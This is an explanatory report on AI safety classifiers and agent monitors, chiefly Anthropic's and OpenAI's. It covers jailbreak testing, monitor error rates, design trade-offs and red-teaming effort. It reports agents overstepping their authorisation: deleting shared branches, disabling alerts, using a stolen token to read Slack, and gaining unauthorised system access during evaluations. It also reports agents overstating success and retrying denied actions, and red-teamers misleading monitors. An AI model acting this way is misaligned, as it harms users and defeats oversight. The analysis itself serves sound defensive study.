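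Another outside tester tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks and got no harmful answers to individual requests. UK AISI developed a new jailbreak for the same kind of request within hours, so testing known jailbreaks was a poor measure of resistance to new ones.

Trajectory Labs, a private testing firm, got Opus 4.8 to exploit a Firefox flaw despite safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. The method had worked on an earlier version, and adapting it to the launch settings took five days. The firm found no universal jailbreak. Anthropic had expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and planned to repair them quickly if a universal jailbreak became public. The results on long agent tasks roughly fit that expectation, but UK AISI's first success came much sooner.

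### The withdrawal and the July classifier

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Their method led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the vulnerability. When Anthropic checked the report, it found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight Chinese model, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit demonstration.

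Anthropic concluded that the method had reached only into the safety margin and had exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. Anthropic's comparison is convincing for the outputs in the report, since an attacker could have got them elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about whether someone could have developed the same method into something more dangerous.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the method in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. That figure applies only to that method. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

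The repair also made Fable 5 less useful for ordinary programming. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say by how much. Anthropic's own list of benign uses includes both secure coding and debugging. Blocking one method of limited danger therefore affected a much larger group of users than the security specialists who had complained in June.

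According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic does not describe CAISI's methods, how long the tests lasted or how many attacks succeeded. CAISI's judgement is compatible with UK AISI's findings, because skilled attackers can still break safeguards that are stronger than any others. As of June 30, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

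Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne for reporting cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, and began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is.

### The August biology update

On August 7, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in much more detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, then generated new data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products.

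The change mainly helps students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Fable 5 can now interpret lab results or explain how cells work, the kinds of requests it had refused in the outside tests. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5. Anthropic says Fable 5 therefore isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

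Anthropic did not publish a false negative rate for the new classifier. It says only that it verified the classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. This leaves unclear how many harmful requests the classifier misses, which matters more than how many harmless ones it diverts. Suppose the old classifier diverted 1,000 biology requests, 10 of them harmful. An 85% reduction would leave 150 diverted requests, which could include all 10 harmful ones or only 5.

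The old classifier blocked almost everything about biology, so it probably missed very few harmful requests that were recognisably about biology. A narrower classifier can at best catch as many of those requests. Anthropic says the new one is better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones, and the detailed rules make this plausible. But a less accurate classifier with a higher threshold could also have produced the 85% reduction.

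### What changed with Fable 5.1

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1 with the same biology safeguards as Fable 5 and revised cyber safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports 85% fewer interventions for medical and biology questions, and roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session for some users. Anthropic had already announced the same biology figure in August, so it is probably not a further improvement. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the safeguards' interventions.

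The cyber change reduced interventions by 60%, and interventions include correct blocks. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard’* describes this as a 60% reduction in false positives. Some of the reduction comes from a more permissive policy rather than a more accurate classifier. Fable 5.1 is now allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which mostly helps defenders because they have access to their own code. It is still not allowed to look for them in compiled programs, the form in which attackers usually encounter other people's software.

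Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says the new safeguards block much less defensive coding than Fable 5's did, but still trigger more often than those on Opus 5. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking.

Anthropic reported missed harmful requests for cybersecurity but not for biology. Fable 5.1's classifiers got the maximum score on a test of recall across all the harmful categories. This result rules out large gaps in coverage but doesn't show how the classifiers would do on harder cases. Anthropic built another test, on finding vulnerabilities, from real traffic that its monitoring probes had flagged, so the test contained no requests that those probes had missed.

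Attacks on Fable 5.1 produced mixed but generally encouraging results:

- Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on tasks that required exploiting known flaws. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions it did end up with a working exploit, by combining Fable 5.1's answers to permitted requests with work from a weaker model.
- 10a Labs, another testing firm, sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing that it could have turned into a weapon.
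- Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information on 2 of 100 dual-use questions and on none of 100 harmful ones.
- Anthropic's automated attacker did about as well as it had against Fable 5.

The four exploits show a limit of any classifier that evaluates one conversation at a time. Each request was acceptable under Anthropic's policy, so blocking it would have required either a stricter policy or a monitor that could connect separate requests. Anthropic expects weaker models could have produced comparable results on their own, which would make these cases less serious.

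Fallback also becomes less restrictive as the weaker models improve. Without safeguards, Opus 5 produced complete Firefox exploits in 52.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. This is probably why Fable 5.1 still sends flagged cyber requests to Opus 4.8, even though Opus 5 is newer and Anthropic originally planned to use the latest Opus model.

### Vetted access and 30-day data retention

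Anthropic relaxes the safeguards for professionals after verifying who they are. In June, members of Project Glasswing received Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic also planned to give a small number of biomedical researchers access with the cyber safeguards but without the biology and chemistry safeguards. It has since opened a Life Sciences Verification Program, which offers vetted professionals more permissive versions of its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models.

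Security professionals can apply to the Cyber Verification Program. As of September, it gave participants more freedom with Opus 5, and Anthropic planned to add Mythos 5.1. Customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can also use Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.1. It scans code for flaws and suggests repairs for a person to review. This gives customers some of the stronger model's defensive abilities without direct access to it.

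With Fable 5, Anthropic also began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic on its most capable models, including traffic through other companies' cloud services. Business customers used to stricter terms could not opt out. Anthropic says it does not use the data to train new models, logs every time an employee looks at it, and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases.

The purpose of storing conversations is to find attacks that no single exchange reveals, such as those a user spreads over many requests, and to identify false positives. Without stored conversations, a developer has to rely much more on real-time monitoring, as OpenAI does for customers whose records it cannot keep.

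Data retention is a serious obstacle for organisations that handle confidential material. In September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that would store the retained data in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls. According to ITPro, the company planned to offer it to enterprise customers later in 2026.

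## Reasoning monitors that watch agents at work

An AI agent can do serious damage while working on a harmless request, for example by deleting files that its user wanted to keep. A monitor that checks only for dangerous requests will not catch this, so Anthropic and OpenAI also run monitors that check whether an agent's actions stay within what the user authorised. In Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, a monitor can approve or refuse risky actions before they run. The monitor that OpenAI added with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 instead runs alongside the agent and can stop it, but sometimes too late to prevent harm. In Anthropic's first published tests, Claude Code's monitor wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of a small set of real actions that exceeded what the user had authorised. OpenAI has published no error rates for the Astra monitor.

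### Judging whether an action was authorised

The same command can be right or wrong depending on what the user wanted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's log of incidents. One user asked the agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work on a program. The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to a colleague.

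Anthropic distinguishes four reasons for such actions. An agent may be overeager, misjudge what an action will affect, follow instructions that an attacker has planted in a file or web page (a prompt injection), or pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic tuned its monitor mainly for overeagerness and honest mistakes because it had real examples of both.

OpenAI has had similar problems. Its *How we measure alignment* describes an agent that disabled security alerts because a user had told it not to send Slack messages. Rai reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026) that OpenAI held back the model partly because it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks.

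Long runs are harder to judge. A user may approve one deletion early on, and the agent may treat that as permission for another 200 steps later. Finding a password and connecting to a database can each look reasonable, but together they may amount to a break-in.

### Checking before an action or alongside it

An approval monitor can prevent the first harmful action, but the agent has to wait for every verdict. A monitor that runs alongside the agent causes no delay, so it can take longer and read more of the run. Suppose an agent acts every five seconds and a monitor needs 20 seconds to reach a verdict. The agent would be several times slower if it had to wait for approval before each action. If the monitor ran alongside instead, the agent could take about four more actions before the monitor stepped in, and just one action can delete a database.

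In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the runs had ended. A new classifier in its internal test environments now blocks escape attempts before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

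### OpenAI's monitor for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI modelled Astra's monitor on the one it uses internally. OpenAI had expanded its internal monitoring after July 2026, when its agents compromised systems at the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. The customer version is separate from the same model's misuse monitors, which check for users seeking dangerous help.

The monitor reads the agent's chain of thought, its actions, and the inputs and outputs of the conversation. It looks for signs that the agent has gone beyond its instructions, for example by transferring sensitive data without permission or making destructive changes the user did not request. According to OpenAI, reading the actions alone would often be enough to catch the most destructive behaviour. Reading the reasoning helps with subtler cases, such as telling an honest mistake from deliberately poor work.

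If the monitor detects a potentially serious problem, it can pause or end the conversation automatically. In some products, the user can then read an explanation, review what the agent did and decide whether to resume. The monitor keeps running if they do. Coverage depends on how the customer reaches the model:

| Product or interface | Coverage | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Codex and ChatGPT | The agent's whole run | Pause or end the task; the user may be able to resume |
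| Responses API, with stored reasoning or a continuous connection | The agent's whole run | Stop the task, with no way to resume |
| Responses API, stateless requests | Each request separately | Alert the customer, but no automatic pause |
| Chat Completions API | None | None |

The monitor cannot link stateless requests into one run because they have no lasting identifier. Enterprise customers can set up automatic alerts, but their own staff or software then has to stop the agent. OpenAI leaves out Chat Completions because Astra cannot reason and use tools at the same time through that interface. This gap is probably small, since the monitor is for agents that use tools.

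OpenAI acknowledges that the monitor can miss misaligned behaviour and that harmful actions can occur before it intervenes. The company relies mainly on Astra's training to prevent such behaviour and treats the monitor as a second layer. OpenAI hopes that future models will behave well enough never to trigger it.

A simulation of Astra's work inside OpenAI roughly shows how much the monitor's threshold matters. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks, had Astra redo the last turn of each, and used a monitor to rate any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, and severity 4 means the behaviour is part of a broader misaligned plan.

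The monitor raised 34 flags at severity 3, or about one for every 1,600 tasks, and none at severity 4. In one severity 3 case, the user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Another 13.62% of tasks received flags at severity 1 or 2, often for behavior such as overstating success.

Pausing at every flag would therefore interrupt about one task in seven, while pausing only at severity 3 would rarely interrupt anyone. OpenAI says the customer monitor acts on potentially high-severity problems and has conservative thresholds, but not where those thresholds fall on this scale. The simulation covered only OpenAI employees' tasks, and a flagged agent may not have misbehaved.

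OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the company added the monitor to all tool-using work by external customers "with significant compute cost", but gives no figure. The amount of compute probably depends heavily on the length of the run, because the monitor has to process the agent's reasoning as well as its actions.

### Auto-review in Codex

Codex also has an approval monitor called auto-review. By default, Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands without network access. It needs permission to do anything outside the sandbox. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026) that frequent permission requests led people to turn the restrictions off or approve commands they did not understand. A sizable minority of OpenAI's own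 users had let Codex run any command beginning with "python", which allows almost anything.

With auto-review, a separate agent decides whether to allow an action, instead of the user. When auto-review was released in April 2026, this agent ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking. It considers what the user asked for, the security policy and the likely effect of the action. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, auto-review changes only the reviewer, not the sandbox or its limits.

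Most actions never reach the reviewer because they stay within the sandbox. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 did so. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so users faced three interruptions instead of 720.

Trębacz and colleagues report these results without sample sizes:

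| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Real requests that users had approved | 99.1% approved |
| Synthetic overeager actions | 90.3% denied |
| Synthetic prompt injections aimed at running code, stealing secrets or uploading data | 99.3% denied |
| Synthetic prompt injections of all types | 90.2% denied |
| Hard cases from MonitoringBench | At least one action denied in 96.1% |

The 99.1% figure implies a false positive rate of up to 0.9% on reviewed actions, though the true rate may be slightly lower because users sometimes approve actions they should not. Trębacz and colleagues say that auto-review missed more injections in the wider test mainly because the extra cases were not serious enough to deny.

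Auto-review doesn't check what the agent does inside the sandbox, so it could miss an agent that damages the user's project or writes harmful code there. Red-teamers also found ways to mislead it into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against relying on it to stop a model that hides its intentions. Astra's monitor can help with these cases because it follows the whole run.

An approval monitor also works better if the agent accepts a denial. OpenAI tested how agents respond by starting runs just after one. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the denial in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying something similar, and Astra never did. OpenAI created the test after training Astra, so the model could not have been trained on it. Astra may still behave differently in other situations.

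### Auto mode in Claude Code

Anthropic introduced auto mode in Claude Code in March 2026 because users were approving 93% of permission requests, and the company suspected that many had stopped reading them. Auto mode allows some actions without review, such as reading files or editing them inside the project folder. A classifier checks the rest, including most shell commands and anything that contacts an outside service.

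The classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch, works in two stages:

1. A fast check gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to block if in doubt.
2. If the first check flags the action, the same model examines it again and reasons step by step before deciding.

This is a cascade with the same model in both stages. The second stage reuses nearly all of the computation the first stage used to read the prompt, so the extra computation is mainly for writing the reasoning.

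The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or its tool results. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It removed the tool results because they may contain planted instructions. A separate probe scans those results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look like an attack.

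Hiding this material removes some useful evidence. For example, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked up the name or invented it. But the classifier did worse on overeager actions when Anthropic included the material. When Anthropic hid the user's messages as well, the classifier missed even fewer dangerous actions but blocked things that the user had plainly requested.

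Unlike auto mode, OpenAI's Astra monitor reads the agent's reasoning, so it may catch a harmful plan whose individual commands look innocent. Auto mode doesn't rely on that reasoning, so it can catch a harmful command even if the agent conceals its purpose.

Anthropic published these error rates at launch:

| Test set | Sample size | Error measured | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
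| Tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms but let through more dangerous actions. The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for everyday use because it comes from real mistakes, but it represents only about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

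In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had approved the action. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change does not give permission to overwrite the project's history. Better instructions did not solve this without causing other problems. Anthropic considers auto mode much safer than switching off permission checks, but arguably worse than careful review of every action.

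### How small error rates add up over a run

A false positive rate of 0.4% sounds negligible, but an agent may take hundreds of actions. If p is the false positive rate per action and n is the number of harmless actions that the monitor reviews, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For 300 reviewed actions, this is 1 − 0.996³⁰⁰, or about 70%.

| Reviewed actions | Expected false alarms | Chance of at least one |
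|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4 | 33% |
| 300 | 1.2 | 70% |
| 500 | 2.0 | 87% |

The formula assumes that errors are independent, but they probably cluster, for example when a project uses an unfamiliar server. More runs would then finish without a false alarm, but a few would have many.

When auto mode's classifier denies an action, it gives the agent a reason, and the agent can try a safer approach. Auto mode would be useless for long runs if every false alarm ended the task. The system stops to ask the user only after three denials in a row or 20 in total, and it ends the task if nobody is there to ask. With the first stage alone, a run of 300 reviewed actions would have about 25 false alarms and would usually hit the limit of 20.

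Reports from real use suggest that interruptions are less frequent than in the example. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, roughly 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto since mid-May included a denial. Even if every denial were a mistake, a false positive rate of 0.4% would produce that share with only about 26 reviewed actions per session. Gusto's sessions probably had few actions that needed review, or the classifier made fewer mistakes there than in Anthropic's test.

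### Auto mode compared with human reviewers

In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default in Claude Code on most of its individual and team plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) supports the decision with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers. Each tester saw one permission request for a clearly dangerous command during a coding session. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

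The experiment is good evidence that people stop reading permission requests. It probably exaggerates auto mode's advantage, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas auto mode's known weakness is judging whether the user agreed. OpenAI's Astra monitor may have a similar problem, since users who approve requests without reading them may also resume a paused task without checking what went wrong.

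Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions with auto mode. This comparison is weaker, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

Outside tests gave mixed results. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the user's project, which cut its miss rate from 12% to 7%. Apollo had kept some of the attacks secret, so the improvement did not come only from fixing known examples.

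Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injections against its own and OpenAI's agents. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with auto-review. Most of this gap seems to come from the models, because an average of only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Claude models without auto mode. The test is more informative about auto-review, which stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, since Sol's rate without it was 19.03%. OpenAI has updated auto-review since the test.

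Researchers in Hong Kong and Zurich found much higher error rates on deliberately ambiguous tasks. BestHub reports in *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* that auto mode missed 115 of 142 unsafe actions (81.0%) and blocked 22 of 111 safe ones (19.8%). The tasks tested how well it judges what the user has consented to, which Anthropic had already identified as a weakness. The figures cover all of auto mode, so some misses may have been actions that the classifier never checked. They are weak evidence about ordinary work, where requests are usually clearer and unsafe actions much rarer, but they are a good reason not to give an agent vague instructions on important systems. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes.

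The software developer Simon Willison objects to relying on AI for this kind of protection at all, because its decisions are unpredictable. He prefers a sandbox that enforces fixed limits on files and network connections. He also points out that auto mode lets agents install the software packages a project lists, so it would not stop an attack hidden in one of them. A sandbox is more dependable for blocking actions that an agent should never take. But it can't distinguish file deletions the user wanted from those they didn't, so an agent with useful permissions still needs another check.

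### Monitors that turn activations into text

OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning less reliable for monitoring than its predecessor's. At Anthropic, Lindsey reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey's team therefore sees a more urgent need for monitors that examine activations directly.

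A probe can do this, but it only gives a score for whatever its developers trained it to detect. Anthropic has also developed a way to turn activations into readable descriptions, which can reveal problems that nobody thought to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model to work together:

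activations → first copy → text description → second copy → reconstructed activations

Training rewards both copies when the reconstructed activations closely match the originals. The second copy reconstructs them from the description alone, so the first copy has to include as much useful information in it as it can. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model had recognised a test without saying so.

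The descriptions can still be wrong, because training rewards accurate reconstruction, not truthful or readable text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings with other methods. Writing descriptions also takes far more computation than running a probe, because it requires a full-sized language model. A monitor of this kind would probably have to examine selected moments in a run rather than every token.

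According to Lindsey, some of Anthropic's production monitors are now based on tools that translate activations into text, but these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Because their descriptions may sometimes be wrong, they would be a poor basis for stopping an agent automatically. Errors would matter less if developers used the descriptions only to decide what another monitor or a human reviewer should examine.

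## How the reported costs and test results compare

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all reported their monitors' performance, but in such different units that few of the figures are comparable. Only Anthropic gives the overhead of a complete system, which is roughly 1% of the computation needed to serve a large model. The published rates of blocked work use different denominators, and an hour of red-teaming in one programme can achieve as much as twenty in another. The best comparison across developers comes from the research group FAR.AI, which ran the same attacks on four companies' models in July 2026 and found two of them easy to break.

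| Developer and system | Date | What fires | Compute overhead and its baseline | Share flagged or refused, and of what | Test effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, updated classifiers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | Input or output classifier | 23.7% of the model's running cost | 0.38 percentage points more refusals of conversations | Public demo, about 3,700 hours | One universal jailbreak, one borderline |
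| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Input or output classifier | Not given | Not given | Bounty, hours not given | A few potentially effective jailbreaks |
| OpenAI, biology monitor on GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | Topical classifier, then reasoning monitor | Not given | Not given | About 380 hours by biologists, plus other tests | UK AISI found one jailbreak past every layer |
| Google DeepMind, research on Gemini 2.5 Flash | Jan 2026 | Probe; language model for uncertain cases | Probe alone: under 1/10,000 of a language-model monitor | Probe alone: 0.7% of short ordinary test prompts | Automated rewriting, one attempt per attack | Probe missed 42% |
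| Anthropic, final system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Jan 2026 | Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% of the previous generation's | 0.05% of exchanges | About 1,736 hours | One high-risk finding, none on all eight questions |
| OpenAI, cyber monitor on GPT-5.3-Codex | Feb 2026 | Topical classifier, then reasoning monitor | Not given | Not given | 1,375 hours | Six universal jailbreaks |
| Anthropic, auto mode in Claude Code | Mar 2026 | Fast check, then reasoning by the same model | Not given | 0.4% of harmless actions | 52 real overeager actions | 17% missed |
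| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Probe and classifier | Not given | Under 5% of sessions | About 1,000 hours in a public competition | No universal jailbreak |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | Probe pauses the answer, second check decides | Not given | 1% of benign biology test requests | 700,000 GPU-hours, plus UK AISI | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every UK AISI round |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Sept 2026 | Same as GPT-5.6 Sol | Not given | 4.7% of benign biology test requests | Four private firms, hours not given | No qualifying jailbreak |
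| OpenAI, agent monitor on GPT-6 Astra | Sept 2026 | Reasoning monitor alongside the agent | "Significant", no figure | Not given | Not given | Not given |

The safest comparisons are between figures from the same test. Cunningham and colleagues measured four Anthropic systems using the same compute baseline and rule for success, and SecureBio sent its biology requests to both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Comparing one developer's figures with another's is much riskier. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* notes that developers have usually described their safeguards in their own terms and compared each model with its predecessor. Those comparisons can show progress, but customers and regulators can't use them to determine whose safeguards are stronger.

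### What the designs share and where they differ

Most of these systems are cascades that pair a screening step that uses little compute with a second check that uses more. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both used probes for screening, and Google had put probes on Gemini. The developers follow each other's work. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, discuss OpenAI's topical classifier as related work. The developers' agreement is therefore weaker evidence for the design than it would be if each had arrived at it independently.

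Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* notes that all three developers also reserve their most capable cyber configurations for vetted users. Verified access makes strict default settings easier to justify, because the specialists most affected by false alarms can get access through verification instead.

At the screening stage, OpenAI's topical classifier escalates everything about biology or cybersecurity, while Anthropic's probe escalates only what looks like misuse. The designs also differ in how they make the final decision. After escalation, Anthropic's probe still has slightly more than half of the weight in that decision, while OpenAI appears to leave it to the second check. Google DeepMind's research cascade uses only the probe's score when that score is very high or very low.

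The response to a flag also varies. GPT-5.6 Sol pauses the answer, Fable 5 hands the request to a weaker model, and the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 refused the request. A developer can tolerate far more flags from a monitor that only pauses an answer than from one that refuses, so a higher flag rate does not by itself mean a worse product.

### Converting the compute figures

Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's final system adds 3.5% of the cost that the previous generation added. If that generation added the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues estimated for their 2025 system, the final system adds about 0.8% to the cost of running the model. By the same calculation, the single exchange classifier would add about 36% and the cascade without a probe about 6.6%.

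These numbers are calculated rather than measured, and they combine figures for two different systems. In the 2025 system, both classifiers came from Claude 3.5 Haiku and guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The "previous generation" system in the 2026 comparison used a smaller model to check answers and guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The two papers also seem to count costs differently. Sharma and colleagues worked from public prices, and about 97% of the tokens their classifiers checked were in prompts. If that were also true of the 2026 comparison, using a larger model to check the answers would have barely changed the total cost, but Cunningham and colleagues report that it raised the cost by 50%. They may have measured cost differently, or their traffic may have contained longer answers. The 0.8% figure is therefore only a rough guide, though it is close to Anthropic's own estimate of about 1% for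 Claude Opus 4.

Kramár and colleagues compare the cost of their probes with that of a language model monitor. They say a monitor as capable as the guarded model could double the total cost. On that basis, sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash would add about 8% to the cost of running Flash, and their cascade, at a fiftieth of Flash's cost, would add about 2%. The true figures are probably lower, because the monitor reads only the prompt and doesn't write a full answer.

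The probe adds very little to any of these totals. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a model needs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so their example model with 27 billion parameters needs about 54 billion per token. The probe's 377,000 operations add about 0.0007%, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would add about 15% if it read every token.

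OpenAI gives no overhead figure for any of the monitors in the table, Google gives none for its live probes, and Anthropic gives none for Fable 5 or auto mode. The 1% figure therefore covers one design on one large model. It does not apply to reasoning monitors, which take more compute to run.

### Three ways of counting blocked work

Three of the published figures look as if they measure the same thing:

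- The system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 0.05% of all exchanges, including any real attempts at misuse. The figure comes from a shadow deployment, so no user saw a refusal and tried again.
- Fewer than 5% of Fable 5's sessions involved a fallback. One flag is enough to count a session, however long it is. As The Hacker News (2026) points out, the figure includes correct blocks, so it limits the total disruption without giving a false positive rate.
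- Astra's safeguards allowed 95.3% of SecureBio's benign biology requests, which means that they refused 4.7%. SecureBio chose the requests, so this says nothing about how often such requests occur in real traffic. It also includes refusals by the model itself.

The similar figures for Astra (4.7%) and Fable 5 ("under 5%") don't show that the two products interrupt people equally often. If only 1% of Astra's traffic resembled SecureBio's requests, refusing 4.7% of that 1% would affect about 0.05% of all traffic.

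A monitor with a low average false-positive rate can also have a high rate for some users. Suppose people send a million exchanges in sessions of 20, and biologists send 5,000 of them. The monitor wrongly flags 500 exchanges, or 0.05%, and 400 of those are from biologists. Each exchange with a biologist has an 8% chance of being wrongly flagged, compared with about 0.01% for everyone else. If p is the chance per exchange and flags are independent, the chance of at least one flag in n exchanges is again 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

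| Group | Per exchange | Per session of 20 exchanges | Per month of 400 exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, if flags fell evenly | 0.05% | 1% | 18% |
| Biologists | 8% | 81% | Over 99.9% |
| Everyone else | 0.01% | 0.2% | 4% |

About 0.6% of all sessions would contain a flag, so the developer could truthfully report that more than 99% of sessions ran without interruption, even though the monitor interrupted four out of five of the biologists' sessions. In practice, flags tend to cluster in particular projects, so some biologists would have fewer interruptions than this and others would find the product unusable.

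Fable 5 was a real case of this kind at its launch, when Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries.

Okonkwo and colleagues avoided the problem of denominators by sending the same harmless biomedical questions to Fable 5 and GPT-5. Their comparison of the two products is fair for July 2026, but Anthropic has since narrowed its biology classifier.

### What an hour of red-teaming is worth

The red-teaming programmes differ in what they counted as success and in what they let testers do:

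| Programme | Definition of success | Access | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public demo, 2025 | One method for all eight questions | Open to anyone, with an automated grader | About 3,700 hours |
| Anthropic's bounty on the final system | High-risk: more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model | API, practice questions and their grading criteria | About 1,736 hours |
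| OpenAI's campaign on its first cyber monitor | One method for all six prompts | Earlier models with blocking switched on | 1,375 hours |
| Public competition on Fable 5's safeguards | A universal jailbreak for cyber tasks | No API and no return to an earlier point after a block | About 1,000 hours |
| UK AISI on GPT-5.6 | A universal jailbreak for cyber requests | The policy, the monitor's reasoning and live classifier decisions | Often hours per jailbreak |

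If similar attackers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of r per hour, the chance of finding none in N hours is e^(−rN), which falls to 5% when rN is about 3. A search of N hours that finds nothing is reasonable evidence that such attackers need more than N/3 hours per jailbreak on average. For the 1,736 hours spent on Anthropic's final system, this lower bound is about 580 hours per jailbreak.

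The calculation wrongly treats all hours as interchangeable. Suppose a jailbreak takes one skilled person 50 hours of continuous work. A group of 100 people who each try for 10 hours will find nothing, while 10 people who each try for 100 hours could all succeed, even though both groups spend 1,000 hours in total. Persistence may matter especially for biology and chemistry, where Gray Swan found in its tests that safeguards weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

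Results can differ greatly between testers, as they did for OpenAI's first cyber monitor. OpenAI's red-teamers averaged about 229 hours per universal jailbreak, whereas UK AISI took about 10 hours to find one under a somewhat looser definition. A developer with only the 229-hour figure would have badly overestimated its protection against experts.

Programmes measure hours differently. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the 1,736 hours from usage logs divided into five-minute blocks, but relied on participants' own reports for how long each discovery took. Their query counts include only people who triggered the classifiers on more than 5% of their queries, to leave out those who had joined for other reasons. The GPU-hours that OpenAI used for automated searches measure computation and can't be converted into hours of human work.

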